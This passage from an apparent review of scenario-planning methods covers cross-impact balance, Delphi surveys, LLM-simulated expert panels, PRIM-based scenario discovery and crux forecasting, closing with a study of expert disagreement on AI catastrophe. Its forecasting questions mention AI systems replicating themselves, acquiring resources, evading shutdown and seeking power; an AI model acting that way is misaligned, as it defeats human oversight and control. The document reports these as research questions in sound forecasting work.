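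Large matrices also weaken the claim that CIB searches every combination. Software can easily check 59,000 combinations, but Ross and Ross had fifteen factors with more than 14 million, and they ran many random simulations instead of listing all the consistent ones.

Cross-impact balance analysis also assumes that each influence is the same in every scenario, because it simply adds influences up. But licensing rules might slow down many small developers and hardly affect a few very large ones. Including more factors does not solve this problem. Weimer-Jehle's remedy is to prepare separate matrices for the different conditions, which adds to the work.

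### Surprising futures

The most serious objection is that the consistency rule may remove the futures people most need to consider. Salo and colleagues point to Weimer-Jehle's own published oil-price example, in which only three of 324 scenarios pass. They also construct a small matrix for which no scenario passes.

Such a matrix can come from reasonable judgements. Suppose the only dimensions are growth and regulation, and that fast growth leads to strict regulation, strict regulation slows growth, slow growth leads governments to loosen the rules, and loose rules speed growth up again. All four combinations fail the test, because each creates pressure to move to the next. Yet a history that followed this cycle would pass through all four cells of the two-by-two matrix. CIB selects states that can sustain themselves, so it can reject a future merely because that future would not last.

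Standard CIB software can at least reveal the circle. In a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession, the analyst starts from any combination, moves the ill-fitting factors to their highest-scoring outcomes, recalculates, and repeats. The sequence ends either in a consistent scenario or in a cycle. But the analyst picks the rule that determines the order of these corrections, so that order does not predict the order of events.

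Salo and colleagues are concerned with safety decisions, such as those about nuclear waste repositories, where an analysis should never understate a risk. If analysts examine only consistent scenarios, they may neglect the danger in all the others. Salo and colleagues accept that this matters less when the stakes are low or the aim is organisational learning, and that analysts can deliberately add dangerous scenarios. But they object that CIB offers no way to tell whether analysts have added enough. They propose translating expert judgements into limits on probabilities and calculating the highest overall risk that those limits allow. Their criticism has considerable force for AI scenarios about catastrophic outcomes, though the probabilities would be hard to estimate.

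One reply is to relax the rule and keep scenarios with a small inconsistency score. In the AI example, allowing a score of 2 would add two scenarios, but both belong in cells that already have one. Another is to impose an outside surprise, such as an international treaty that fixes regulation as strict. The analyst could then ignore the influences on regulation and recalculate the rest. The only consistent result would be slow growth with many developers, so fast growth under strict regulation would still be missing. Both techniques consider more possibilities, but they still rely on the panel's belief that strict regulation holds back growth.

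*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) goes further by varying the judgements themselves in a 15-factor model of decarbonisation. Each run draws every judgement at random around the panel's estimate, with a wider spread where confidence was low and for later years, and adds random shocks. Of 500 runs, 2.8% ended in high emissions, compared with none or almost none of the runs without this sampling. Allowing for uncertainty in the judgements can therefore reveal a future that a single matrix rarely or never produces. The 2.8% depends on how widely Ross let the judgements vary and how large the shocks were, so it is not the probability of high emissions.

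Ross also warns against treating such simulations as validated models, since they still rest on expert judgement, projected forward step by step. Sampling cannot produce a future that depends on a factor missing from the matrix. To find missing factors, Ross suggests going back to stakeholder workshops, scanning for early signs of change, or running scenario discovery on quantitative models.

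## The case for Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey runs in anonymous written rounds, so the experts don't have to meet, as they usually do for workshops and cross-impact panels. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at RAND, where Kahn did his early scenario work. A scenario team can use it to collect factors, rank them, or get judgements for a later step such as a cross-impact matrix.

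### The logistics study

In *Scenarios for the logistics services industry* (2010), von der Gracht and Darkow used a two-round Delphi to describe the German logistics industry in 2025. They first collected possible influences from workshops, futurists, consultancies and published research. They then condensed about 600 entries, presumably with many duplicates, into 38 projections. These are short statements about 2025, for example that paperless transport has become common practice.

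The team split projections that contained conditions, because an expert who accepts only half of a statement cannot give it a sensible probability. Some problems remained, such as a projection that demand for local goods would rise mainly because of resource scarcity, pollution and converging living standards. An expert who expected the rise for other reasons would not have known how to answer.

To recruit a panel, the team listed 72 board members and heads of strategy at Germany's 50 largest logistics companies. It scored them on criteria such as position, education and publications, and invited the highest scorer in each company first. Thirty people from 24 companies took part, and all completed both rounds.

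In the first round, the experts gave each projection a probability, rated its impact on the industry on a five-point scale, and marked it as desirable or not. They also wrote reasons for their probabilities, which gave the team 1,039 usable arguments. The team summarised the answers and arguments, then added and changed projections, bringing the list to 41. In the second round, the experts saw the summary and could revise their probabilities for the projections they had not yet agreed on.

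The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was the measure of agreement. The experts' answers moved closer together on every projection they rated twice. The drop in standard deviation ranged from 4.5% for automated planning systems to 27.9% for paperless transport. The panel ended with consensus on 25 of the 41 projections.

Twelve projections that had both consensus and a high probability became the "probable" scenario. In it, companies routinely buy and produce globally, the world has not solved its energy supply problem, and small logistics firms have merged into global networks. The team also described eight "wildcards", unlikely events with large effects.

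By 2025, a pandemic had disrupted supply chains and the United States had sharply raised tariffs, so two of the eight wildcards had happened in some form. Eight guesses are too few to judge how well the method predicts events, but the pandemic wildcard shows why it helps to keep experts' written arguments as well as their ratings. None of the 41 projections was about a pandemic, and the idea came from arguments that experts wrote under other projections.

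### What a survey adds to a workshop

Participants in a Delphi survey don't know who gave which answer, so a junior strategist can contradict a board member without risk. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) counts this as an advantage over group discussions and brainstorming, where personal sensitivities can distort the result.

A survey can also include people who would never travel to the same meeting. For a Delphi on COVID-19 and European football, Beiderbeck and colleagues gathered 110 experts from clubs, leagues, universities and related businesses within eight weeks, though only about 16% of the people they invited took part. They used a real-time version, in which participants see the latest group results whenever they log in. In their experience, new comments become repetitive after 30 to 40 participants, so a very large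 panel is more useful for comparing groups of experts than for finding new ideas.

Delphi surveys also leave a written record of the panel's reasoning. The logistics study lists nine comments that emerging economies would be slower to catch up in services, alongside others that pointed to economic growth and better education. Readers can see why the panel thought catching up was likely, and can check years later which arguments were wrong.

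But anonymity does not make a narrow panel more representative. Every company on the logistics panel had a turnover of more than €200 million, so the prediction that small firms would merge came entirely from their large competitors. At least 80% of the panel also considered ten of the twelve "probable" developments desirable. The experts may have been right about a promising industry, but Beiderbeck and colleagues warn that participants in many forecasting surveys rate the developments they want as more likely. They recommend checking whether ratings of desirability and likelihood are correlated.

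The organisers also keep much of the power that a workshop gives to its participants. In the logistics study, the panel mostly rated statements that other people had written.

### Where a Delphi fits in a scenario project

Nowack, Endrikat and Guenther (2011), in *Review of Delphi-based scenario studies*, examined how researchers had combined Delphi surveys with scenario planning. They recommend using Delphi in only one phase of a scenario project, so that the team can design the survey for that phase. For example, a survey needs open questions and a varied panel to generate ideas, but precise statements and rating scales to judge them.

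Nowack and colleagues also conclude that Delphi makes scenarios more creative, credible and objective. Their review of study designs supports this conclusion less well than it supports their advice on design, because testing the conclusion would require a comparison with scenarios made without Delphi.

Kosow and Gaßner are more sceptical because a Delphi takes so much time and so many experts. They think it makes more sense to add scenarios to a Delphi study than to run a separate Delphi as the basis for scenarios. In their example, the team took key factors from a two-round Delphi on Europe's energy future and combined them by morphological analysis into three scenarios for 2030, including "Fossil Fuel Wars". The scenarios inevitably left out some of the survey's results.

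The extra step of combining factors matters because experts in a Delphi rate projections one at a time. In the logistics study, the twelve "probable" developments each had an average probability of at least 67%. Even if each were 80% likely and all were independent, the chance of all twelve coming true would be about 7% (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). That chance would be higher if the developments reinforced each other, but we can't tell from the ratings by how much.

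Clustering doesn't solve this problem if it groups projections by their ratings. In the football study, an algorithm sorted the projections into three groups by their ratings for probability, impact and desirability. Two projections can have the same ratings and still contradict each other, so someone has to check that each group makes sense as a single future.

### Agreement and uncertainty

A Delphi survey tends to make experts' opinions converge, but a scenario axis needs a question that is still open. The 12 projections in the logistics scenario are poor candidates for axes because the experts expected all of them. The 16 projections without consensus, which had average probabilities between 40% and 60%, are more promising.

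But experts can also agree that something is uncertain. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that governments will require licences for the most capable AI models by 2035.

| Experts' answers | Average | Spread | Possible use in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| All near 90% | 90% | Narrow | The same outcome in every scenario |
| All near 50% | 50% | Narrow | An axis, because everyone is unsure |
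| Five near 10%, five near 90% | 50% | Wide | An axis, and perhaps a crux |
| All near 5% | 5% | Narrow | A wildcard, if the impact would be high |

A team that discards every projection with consensus would lose the second case, and a team that looks only at averages could not tell it from the third. Choosing axes therefore requires the average, the spread, and the impact rating.

Von der Gracht and Darkow suggest that experts disagree more about developments that are hard to assess. That is plausible, but part of the pattern in their results follows from how averages work. An average estimate near 100% leaves little room for disagreement, and a divided panel's average usually falls somewhere in the middle.

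Feedback between rounds also makes the results harder to interpret. Experts may change an answer because someone else's argument persuaded them, or because they don't want to keep defending an unusual view. In the classical procedure that Kosow and Gaßner describe, only experts who deviate notably from the group must explain their answers, which makes agreement the easier option.

In early RAND experiments with questions that had checkable answers, the group's median moved towards the truth more often than not. For long-range questions, the researchers could report only that opinions converged. If experts converge for the wrong reasons, a real uncertainty can disappear from the final ratings. Comparing the final ratings with those from the first round at least shows where this might have happened.

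### Surveys that look for disagreement

A Delphi survey can end in clusters of estimates instead of consensus, and analysts can compare these clusters as alternative futures, according to a guide from TU Graz, an Austrian university.

The policy Delphi, which dates from 1969, is designed to draw out opposing views. Its organisers recruit informed people from different sides of an issue and ask for the assumptions behind their positions. Participants rate policy options for desirability and feasibility, and the supporting arguments for importance and reliability. A participant can therefore mark an argument as false but still important because other people believe it. A well-designed survey can also help separate disagreements about consequences from conflicts of interest.

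*Beyond upgrading typologies* describes a policy Delphi that produced scenarios for Brazil's honey business. The experts did not have to agree fully on which events belonged in which scenario, but each event could appear in only one. This keeps the scenarios distinct but excludes any development that could occur in several futures.

Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow (2013), in *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development*, made disagreement the basis of the whole exercise. They asked 140 experts from 15 stakeholder groups to assess controversial projections about electric vehicles in 2030, and found a high degree of dissent. They then analysed it in five steps:

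1. They compared the stakeholder groups.
2. They tested whether experts' wishes had influenced their probabilities.
3. They checked the effect of a few extreme answers.
4. They looked for projections on which the panel split into two camps.
5. They used a statistical technique called latent class analysis to find clusters of experts.

The result was seven scenarios that partly conflict with one another. The first four steps help distinguish a lasting division from one that a few outliers or wishful answers could explain. Comparing the groups needs caution because the 140 experts in 15 groups average only about nine per group, and Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 for statistical comparisons. Not every panel will have opposing camps, and they found little sign of any in their football study.

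Grouping experts by their answers still doesn't directly produce scenario axes. Two groups may differ on twenty projections, and the survey doesn't show which of those differences cause the others. The experts' written reasons offer clues, but finding a crux requires asking them what would change their minds.

### Panels simulated by a language model

Ross and Ross propose simulating experts to avoid the cost of recruiting them. Their system resembles a workshop more than a Delphi survey. One model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts, one each on policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. On each item, every simulated expert states a position and gives reasons. The experts then argue, with instructions not to agree too quickly, and the model records one consensus.

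For Germany's energy transition, this panel chose 15 factors, defined three outcomes for each, and filled in the cross-impact matrix, giving a confidence rating for every score. After 10,000 simulation runs, ten simulated stakeholders chose one pathway, and three more simulated experts converted it into numbers for energy models. The chosen pathway reaches net zero with a limited role for hydrogen. The net-zero result is partly due to the instructions, which favoured pathways that reach net zero by 2050.

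Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so their study shows that the procedure runs from start to finish, but not that its judgements match those of real experts. They do provide the full transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. A critic can use these to trace the stated reason for any score, though that reason may still be wrong. Few human workshops leave such a record.

Agreement means less here than in a human panel, because five characters played by one model are likely to share mistakes that five people answering separately could correct in each other. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help if those models make different errors.

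The disagreements also come from the instructions, so real experts may not disagree on the points disputed in the transcript. A direct test would be to give the model the factors from a new CIB study before the study is published, then compare the model's scores with the human panel's, including the scores on which the humans disagreed.

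## The case for simulation models

Scenario discovery uses a calculation to identify which factors matter most, whereas workshops, cross-impact panels and Delphi surveys rely on people's judgment. Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s as an alternative to narrative scenario planning.

### From model runs to dimensions

The analysts need a simulation model and a plan to test. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes three main steps. First, the analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times, varying all the uncertain inputs together. Second, they mark the runs that matter for the decision, usually those in which the plan misses a target. Third, an algorithm searches for a simple rule about the inputs that picks out the marked runs, such as "rainfall drops by at least 10% and the recycling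 programme misses its goal". The inputs in the rule become the scenario dimensions.

Most analysts use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. With two inputs, the runs can be plotted as dots on a rectangular chart. PRIM starts with a box around all the dots and tries cutting a thin slice off each side. It makes the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining dots, then repeats the process on the smaller box. Afterwards it checks whether adding any slices back would help. If PRIM never cuts along an input, that input stays out of the rule. The method is "patient" because each cut is small; Ter Horst and colleagues cut 5% at a time.

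The way PRIM compares cuts can affect which input enters the rule. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. One input is a category (a, b or c) and the other is a number between 0 and 2, so PRIM can remove either one category or a slice from the top or bottom of the number's range. If PRIM maximises the share of remaining runs that are of interest, it removes a whole category, including five interesting runs. If it divides the improvement in that share by the number of runs removed, it takes a thin slice off the numerical input instead. A simulation model of AI could easily have both types of input, such as computing power (a number) and the type of regulation (a category).

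### Coverage and density

Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and a box holds 150 runs, 120 of them failures. Its coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and its density is 120/150, or 80%. The plan fails four times as often in the box as in the runs overall, but the other 80 failures lie outside it. These figures are not probabilities of failure in the real world, because analysts usually choose runs to cover the range of possibilities, not to match how likely each one is.

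Analysts also want a rule that people can understand, which usually means one with few inputs. Simplicity conflicts with the other two goals. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert 2012) describes a study of American research on low-carbon energy. The goal was to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, and a run failed if the cost to the economy passed a threshold. The analysts combined different assumptions about eight groups of technologies in 384 runs, of which about 77 failed. PRIM produced three candidate rules.

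| Technologies that make too little progress | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 81% | 65% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 58% | 94% |

*Lempert gives the percentages, and the approximate numbers of runs follow from them.*

Every failure involves poor carbon capture, but most runs with poor carbon capture don't fail. Each extra dimension makes the rule a better predictor of failure but also makes it miss more failures. Lempert illustrates the rule with two dimensions, which would fit a two-by-two matrix, but the calculation doesn't determine how many to use, so users have to decide which balance suits them.

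### California's water

California's water planning shows how much the dimensions can depend on the method. For the state's 2005 water plan, staff and an advisory committee wrote three narrative scenarios: current trends, a less resource-intensive future and a more resource-intensive one. Groves, Matyac and Hawkins (2005), in *Quantified Scenarios of 2030 California Water Demand*, built a simple model to quantify them. The inputs that could differ between scenarios included population growth, housing, employment, irrigated land and the share of unmet environmental needs that the state would supply, all of which affect demand. The narrative scenarios did not address supply or include new water-management strategies.

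In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) instead defined the key scenarios for the state's water problem as those most important to the choices decision-makers faced. They found these scenarios by statistically analyzing many model runs.

Lempert describes a RAND project with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California that shows what such an analysis can select. The agency's 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600% by 2025, and it did not account for climate change. Stakeholder workshops helped define the goals, alternative plans and uncertain factors. The analysts then ran a model 200 times, varying the weather, demand trends and how well the agency's programmes worked. They counted any run with a water shortage as a failure.

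The rule used three of the six uncertain inputs. The plan was at serious risk of shortages if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the capture of rain as groundwater dropped by at least 3%, and the recycling programme missed its goals. All three had to happen together. The analysts called this scenario "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling".

None of these conditions concerns demand, although the analysts varied demand too. A manager who tested the agency's plan only against different levels of demand, as in the state's scenarios, could have missed the combination of conditions that threatened it.

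The result also gave the managers a more specific question: whether the dry scenario was likely enough to justify extra measures to save water, which would help in that scenario but could waste money otherwise. The analysts calculated that investing in efficiency immediately might be worthwhile if the dry scenario had a probability above 25%, and their best estimate was 30%. Because the two figures were so close, none of the four plans they had compared seemed robust. They then worked with the managers to develop plans that include later investments only if certain warning signs appear.

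This is not a controlled comparison of two ways to choose axes, because the state's scenarios covered all of California and the state expected to add supply in its 2010 plan. Participants in a workshop about the agency's own plan might well have named rainfall as a key factor, but they would have had more trouble working out that a 3% drop in groundwater capture could matter, or that the danger came from three conditions occurring together.

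### Testing relevance instead of assuming it

In a workshop, participants rank factors by impact before anyone has calculated what that impact is. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen argue that reducing a long list to a few drivers at the start loses interesting combinations. They favour scenario discovery, which explores the combinations first and reduces the list afterwards. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) adds that people are bad at reasoning about delays, feedback and other nonlinear effects. If this is the main difficulty, improving how workshops are run won't solve it.

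Scenario discovery also doesn't require two axes. In a project for Israel's energy ministry, analysts compared four strategies for developing natural gas. One input, the cost of imported liquefied gas relative to gas from Israel's deep-water fields, explained most of the differences in performance. A team using a two-by-two matrix would have had to add a second axis that mattered much less.

The Israeli analysts also tested a surprise, the loss of gas supplies from Egypt, and found that it did not change the ranking of the strategies. Lempert sees such tests as a way to decide which surprises deserve attention. A workshop might have devoted a whole scenario to the cut-off because it was dramatic.

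Lempert also expects the method to help people who disagree, because they only have to discuss where a specific plan could fail, not which futures are most likely. He cites a government exercise in which participants split into three groups with contradictory interpretations of the axes, and each group published its own report. An axis defined as a 10% fall in precipitation leaves less room for conflicting interpretations. When RAND applied scenario discovery to a proposed renewal of the American terrorism insurance programme, opponents called the analysis "insidious" but did not dispute the choice of scenarios. This is only weak evidence that the method reduces disagreement, because critics who reject a whole analysis may not bother to object to its scenarios.

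Lempert acknowledges that many of these claims rest on observations of particular projects and need more rigorous tests. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) has since used experiments and interviews to study how users judge such scenarios.

### What the model leaves out

Like CIB, scenario discovery can't reveal a factor that nobody included. The energy study varied only the performance of technologies, so it could not have found that political opposition was the greatest danger. Similarly, a model of AI progress whose inputs are chips, data and investment can't produce an axis about international treaties.

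Using a simulation model doesn't guarantee that scenarios will include surprises, though advocates hope that systematic searches will uncover them. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies, in which none of the studies that used simulation models considered surprise. Scenario discovery probably searches more combinations of inputs than those studies did, but the inputs are familiar, so it can only find surprises that the model can produce.

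The results also depend on the range over which analysts vary each input. An input that they vary only a little will probably have little effect on the results and drop out of the rule. The Inland Empire analysis therefore shows that demand was less important over the range the analysts tried, not that it could never cause a shortage. Choosing that range takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the two extremes of a workshop axis.

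### What counts as failure

The dimensions also depend on the threshold for failure. Steinmann and colleagues warn that analysts usually have to reduce complicated results to a yes-or-no classification, and that how they do this affects the rest of the analysis.

In an invented example, changing only the threshold for failure changes the number of scenario dimensions. Suppose drought adds 6 units to a region's water shortage, population growth adds 3 and leaking pipes add 2, and each of these either happens or doesn't. If a shortage of 6 or more counts as failure, the plan fails if and only if there is a drought, so drought is the only dimension. If the threshold is 9, the plan fails only when drought and population growth happen together, which gives two dimensions. If it is 11, the plan fails only when all three happen, so leaking pipes become the third dimension.

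Changing the plan has a similar effect. If the region builds a desalination plant that cancels out the effect of drought, the shortage cannot exceed 5, so there are no failures left to explain at any of the three thresholds.

Advocates can reply that this dependence is deliberate, because a scenario meant to test a plan should change with the plan. Analysts can also try several thresholds and report which dimensions keep appearing. These answers are good for a water agency with a plan and a legal duty to supply its customers, but weaker for scenarios written for the public. Lempert acknowledges that the approach is difficult for bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scenarios serve many users with different policies, and that some organisations may not discuss policies at all. In the long term, he suggests a service that lets users generate scenarios for their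 own decisions.

General-purpose AI scenarios have the same problem. A regulator's licensing scheme and a company's investment plan can fail for different reasons, so an analysis of one would probably give the wrong axes for the other.

Searching for futures where a plan fails also leaves the other futures poorly described. The Inland Empire project put every future outside the dry scenario into a single category called "Favorable Conditions". This is enough to test a plan but not to explore the range of possible futures, so some methods select scenarios for diversity as well as vulnerability.

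### Whether the algorithm matters

Different algorithms can also draw different boxes around the same failures. Ter Horst and colleagues found four earlier comparisons of algorithms, all of which used ad hoc test cases and measures. Researchers often designed the cases with particular algorithms in mind. For example, one comparison tested a version of PRIM built for tilted data on data deliberately tilted relative to the inputs. The results are therefore hard to compare or generalise.

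To provide a common test, ter Horst and colleagues created eight artificial shapes that represent regions of failure. Because they know the true shape, they can see how well an algorithm recovers it. They can also blur its edges and add irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 30.

They demonstrated the approach by comparing PRIM with two methods that repeatedly split the data in two. CART, the established method, splits on one input at a time, while the newer HHCART(D) can also split diagonally by combining several inputs. Diagonal splits should have helped, because one test shape was a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and the other was a rotated barbell, with two circles joined by a bar. Each test used 10,000 points, and the shapes had blurred edges.

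| Shape | Algorithm | Regions in the rule | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rotated rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rotated rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

On the rectangle, HHCART(D) had slightly higher coverage and density than PRIM. On the barbell, it covered more of the failures but with lower density. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that it did not outperform the established methods, because its small gains came with much more complicated rules. For example, its single region for the barbell needs four inequalities that each combine both inputs.

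This conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Simplicity deserves a lot of weight in choosing scenario axes, because few workshop participants could write a story about a future in which 0.6 times economic growth minus 0.4 times the fuel price stays below some limit.

The comparison provides less evidence about whether the algorithms choose the right axes. Each shape had only two inputs, and both mattered, so the algorithms had no irrelevant inputs to reject. The new benchmark makes possible a three-way test with many irrelevant inputs, which would be closer to the problem scenario teams face.

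## The case for expert cruxes

Scenario discovery needs a simulation model that includes the factors in dispute. Without one, analysts can instead ask experts how likely an outcome is, and how likely it would be if a particular event happened. If an expert's two answers differ a lot, whether the event will happen is a crux for that expert, which makes it a candidate for a scenario axis.

This method suits AI well because experts disagree widely about its risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Scenarios built on the reasons for such a dispute could show each side the future the other expects.

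### Finding cruxes

Researchers can ask for cruxes in interviews, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did in *Conditional Trees*, or in a paired debate called an adversarial collaboration. In the debate, two people who disagree first summarise each other's views fairly, then look for evidence that would change at least one person's mind.

Either way, people may name questions that sound important but wouldn't affect their conclusions. Conditional forecasts test for this. Each forecaster gives the probability u of the outcome, the probability c that the answer to the crux is yes, and the probability u₁ of the outcome if it is yes. The probability u₀ of the outcome if the answer is no then follows, because the two conditional forecasts have to average out to u:

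u₀ = (u − c·u₁) / (1 − c)

The formula also exposes contradictions between estimates. If someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance overall, the crux a 50% chance of resolving yes, and catastrophe a 30% chance if it does, then the chance of catastrophe after a no would have to be negative.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in podcast interviews instead of questioning people themselves. They used language models to break down the opinions into premises and find where optimists and pessimists conflict. They call a conflict a "root" if it doesn't depend on any of the others. For example, Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the dangers of AI, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. The two agree about the current technology, but not about how fast capabilities will arrive or whether people could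 recover from failures.

These roots are natural candidates for axes. But about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer, and nobody asked the speakers what would change their minds.

Some disputes can't supply a scenario axis because they aren't about what will happen. In a comparison about AI companions, both speakers accept that the companions reduce measured loneliness, but they disagree on whether an artificial partner provides the good that matters. That disagreement could persist in every scenario.

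### Two measures of a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, uses two measures. "Value of information" is how much the answer to a question would change one forecaster's estimate, on average. "Value of discrimination" is how much the answer would narrow the gap between two forecasters' estimates, on average, and it is negative if the gap would widen.

In this invented example, a concerned camp and a sceptical camp consider the same crux.

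| | Concerned camp | Sceptical camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after yes | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after no | 10% | About 0.6% | About 9 points |

A yes raises both camps' forecasts but widens the gap, because the concerned camp moves further. A no brings them closer together.

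On average, the answer moves the concerned camp by 12 points (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10) and the sceptical camp by only 0.8. Percentage points understate its importance to the sceptics, whose forecast would rise fivefold after a yes. The Institute therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which value of information is

c·D(u₁, u) + (1 − c)·D(u₀, u), where D(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

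A question that settled for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have the highest possible value. This crux has about 9% of that value for each camp.

The expected gap depends on the chance of a yes, which the camps also dispute. The Institute combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 21%. The expected gap is then about 14 points, down from 19. On the Institute's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 39%.

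Using its own 40% estimate, the concerned camp would expect a gap of almost 18 points, while the sceptics would expect 11.5. Each camp's current forecast already averages over both answers, so each would expect its own forecast to stay the same on average and the other camp's to move towards it.

### Turning a crux into an axis

The two answers to a crux can serve as the ends of an axis. But a good forecasting question is narrow and has a deadline, so a team may need to broaden it to support a whole scenario. For example, "Will testers find by 2030 that an AI system can evade shutdown?" could become an axis for how well people can control AI. The measured values apply only to the narrow question, so the team should check that experts consider the broader one just as important.

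A team can also start from scenarios and write forecasting questions about them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is coming true. If an axis started as a crux, the team already has at least one such question for it.

A two-by-two matrix needs two cruxes, and the two highest-ranked may depend on each other. The team would have to ask for forecasts that assume answers to both cruxes at once, or use a method such as CIB, to find out whether they do.

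### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The fullest trial of crux-finding on AI took place in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

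The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts of about an hour each. All but one of the questions had a deadline around 2030.

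The discussions changed the forecasts little. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well.

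The table shows how much some of the questions mattered. The first two columns of figures give each camp's median value of information, as a share of the maximum. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair with one member from each camp.

| Question about events by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% smaller |
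| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.4% | 0% | 10.3% larger |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.0% | 0% | 2.1% smaller |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% smaller |
| Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% | 0.1% smaller |
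| Will the US government require tests before AI systems are deployed? | 0% | 0% | Almost unchanged |

The first question, about tests by the organisation METR or a similar group, was the best at reducing disagreement. In the median pair, the sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the concerned participant gave it 22.9%, and the question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. As in the invented example, a yes would widen the gap, to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it, to about 19. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned participant worrying less if testers find nothing.

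Individuals had better cruxes than their camps did. The median concerned participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. But the two camps' lists overlapped little. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

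### Why the cruxes explained so little

One reason is that events before 2030 can reveal only so much about a catastrophe that may happen decades later. The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much they can expect those forecasts to rise. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% would be inconsistent if they expected more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that when people disagree greatly, there is probably no single question that would resolve much of the disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible but not necessarily true. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves give an invented example in which two people put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40%, but agree that it is very likely if a certain event happens and very unlikely if it doesn't.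 They disagree only about whether the event will happen, so finding out would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

The real camps seem to disagree more about the long run. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). But the concerned camp's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. These long-run questions may be better axes than any of the 2030 cruxes, though the study didn't measure them the same way.

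Some of the disagreement came from differences in general outlook rather than from views about AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. A team can't use this difference as an axis, but it can write some scenarios in which the world changes slowly and others in which it doesn't.

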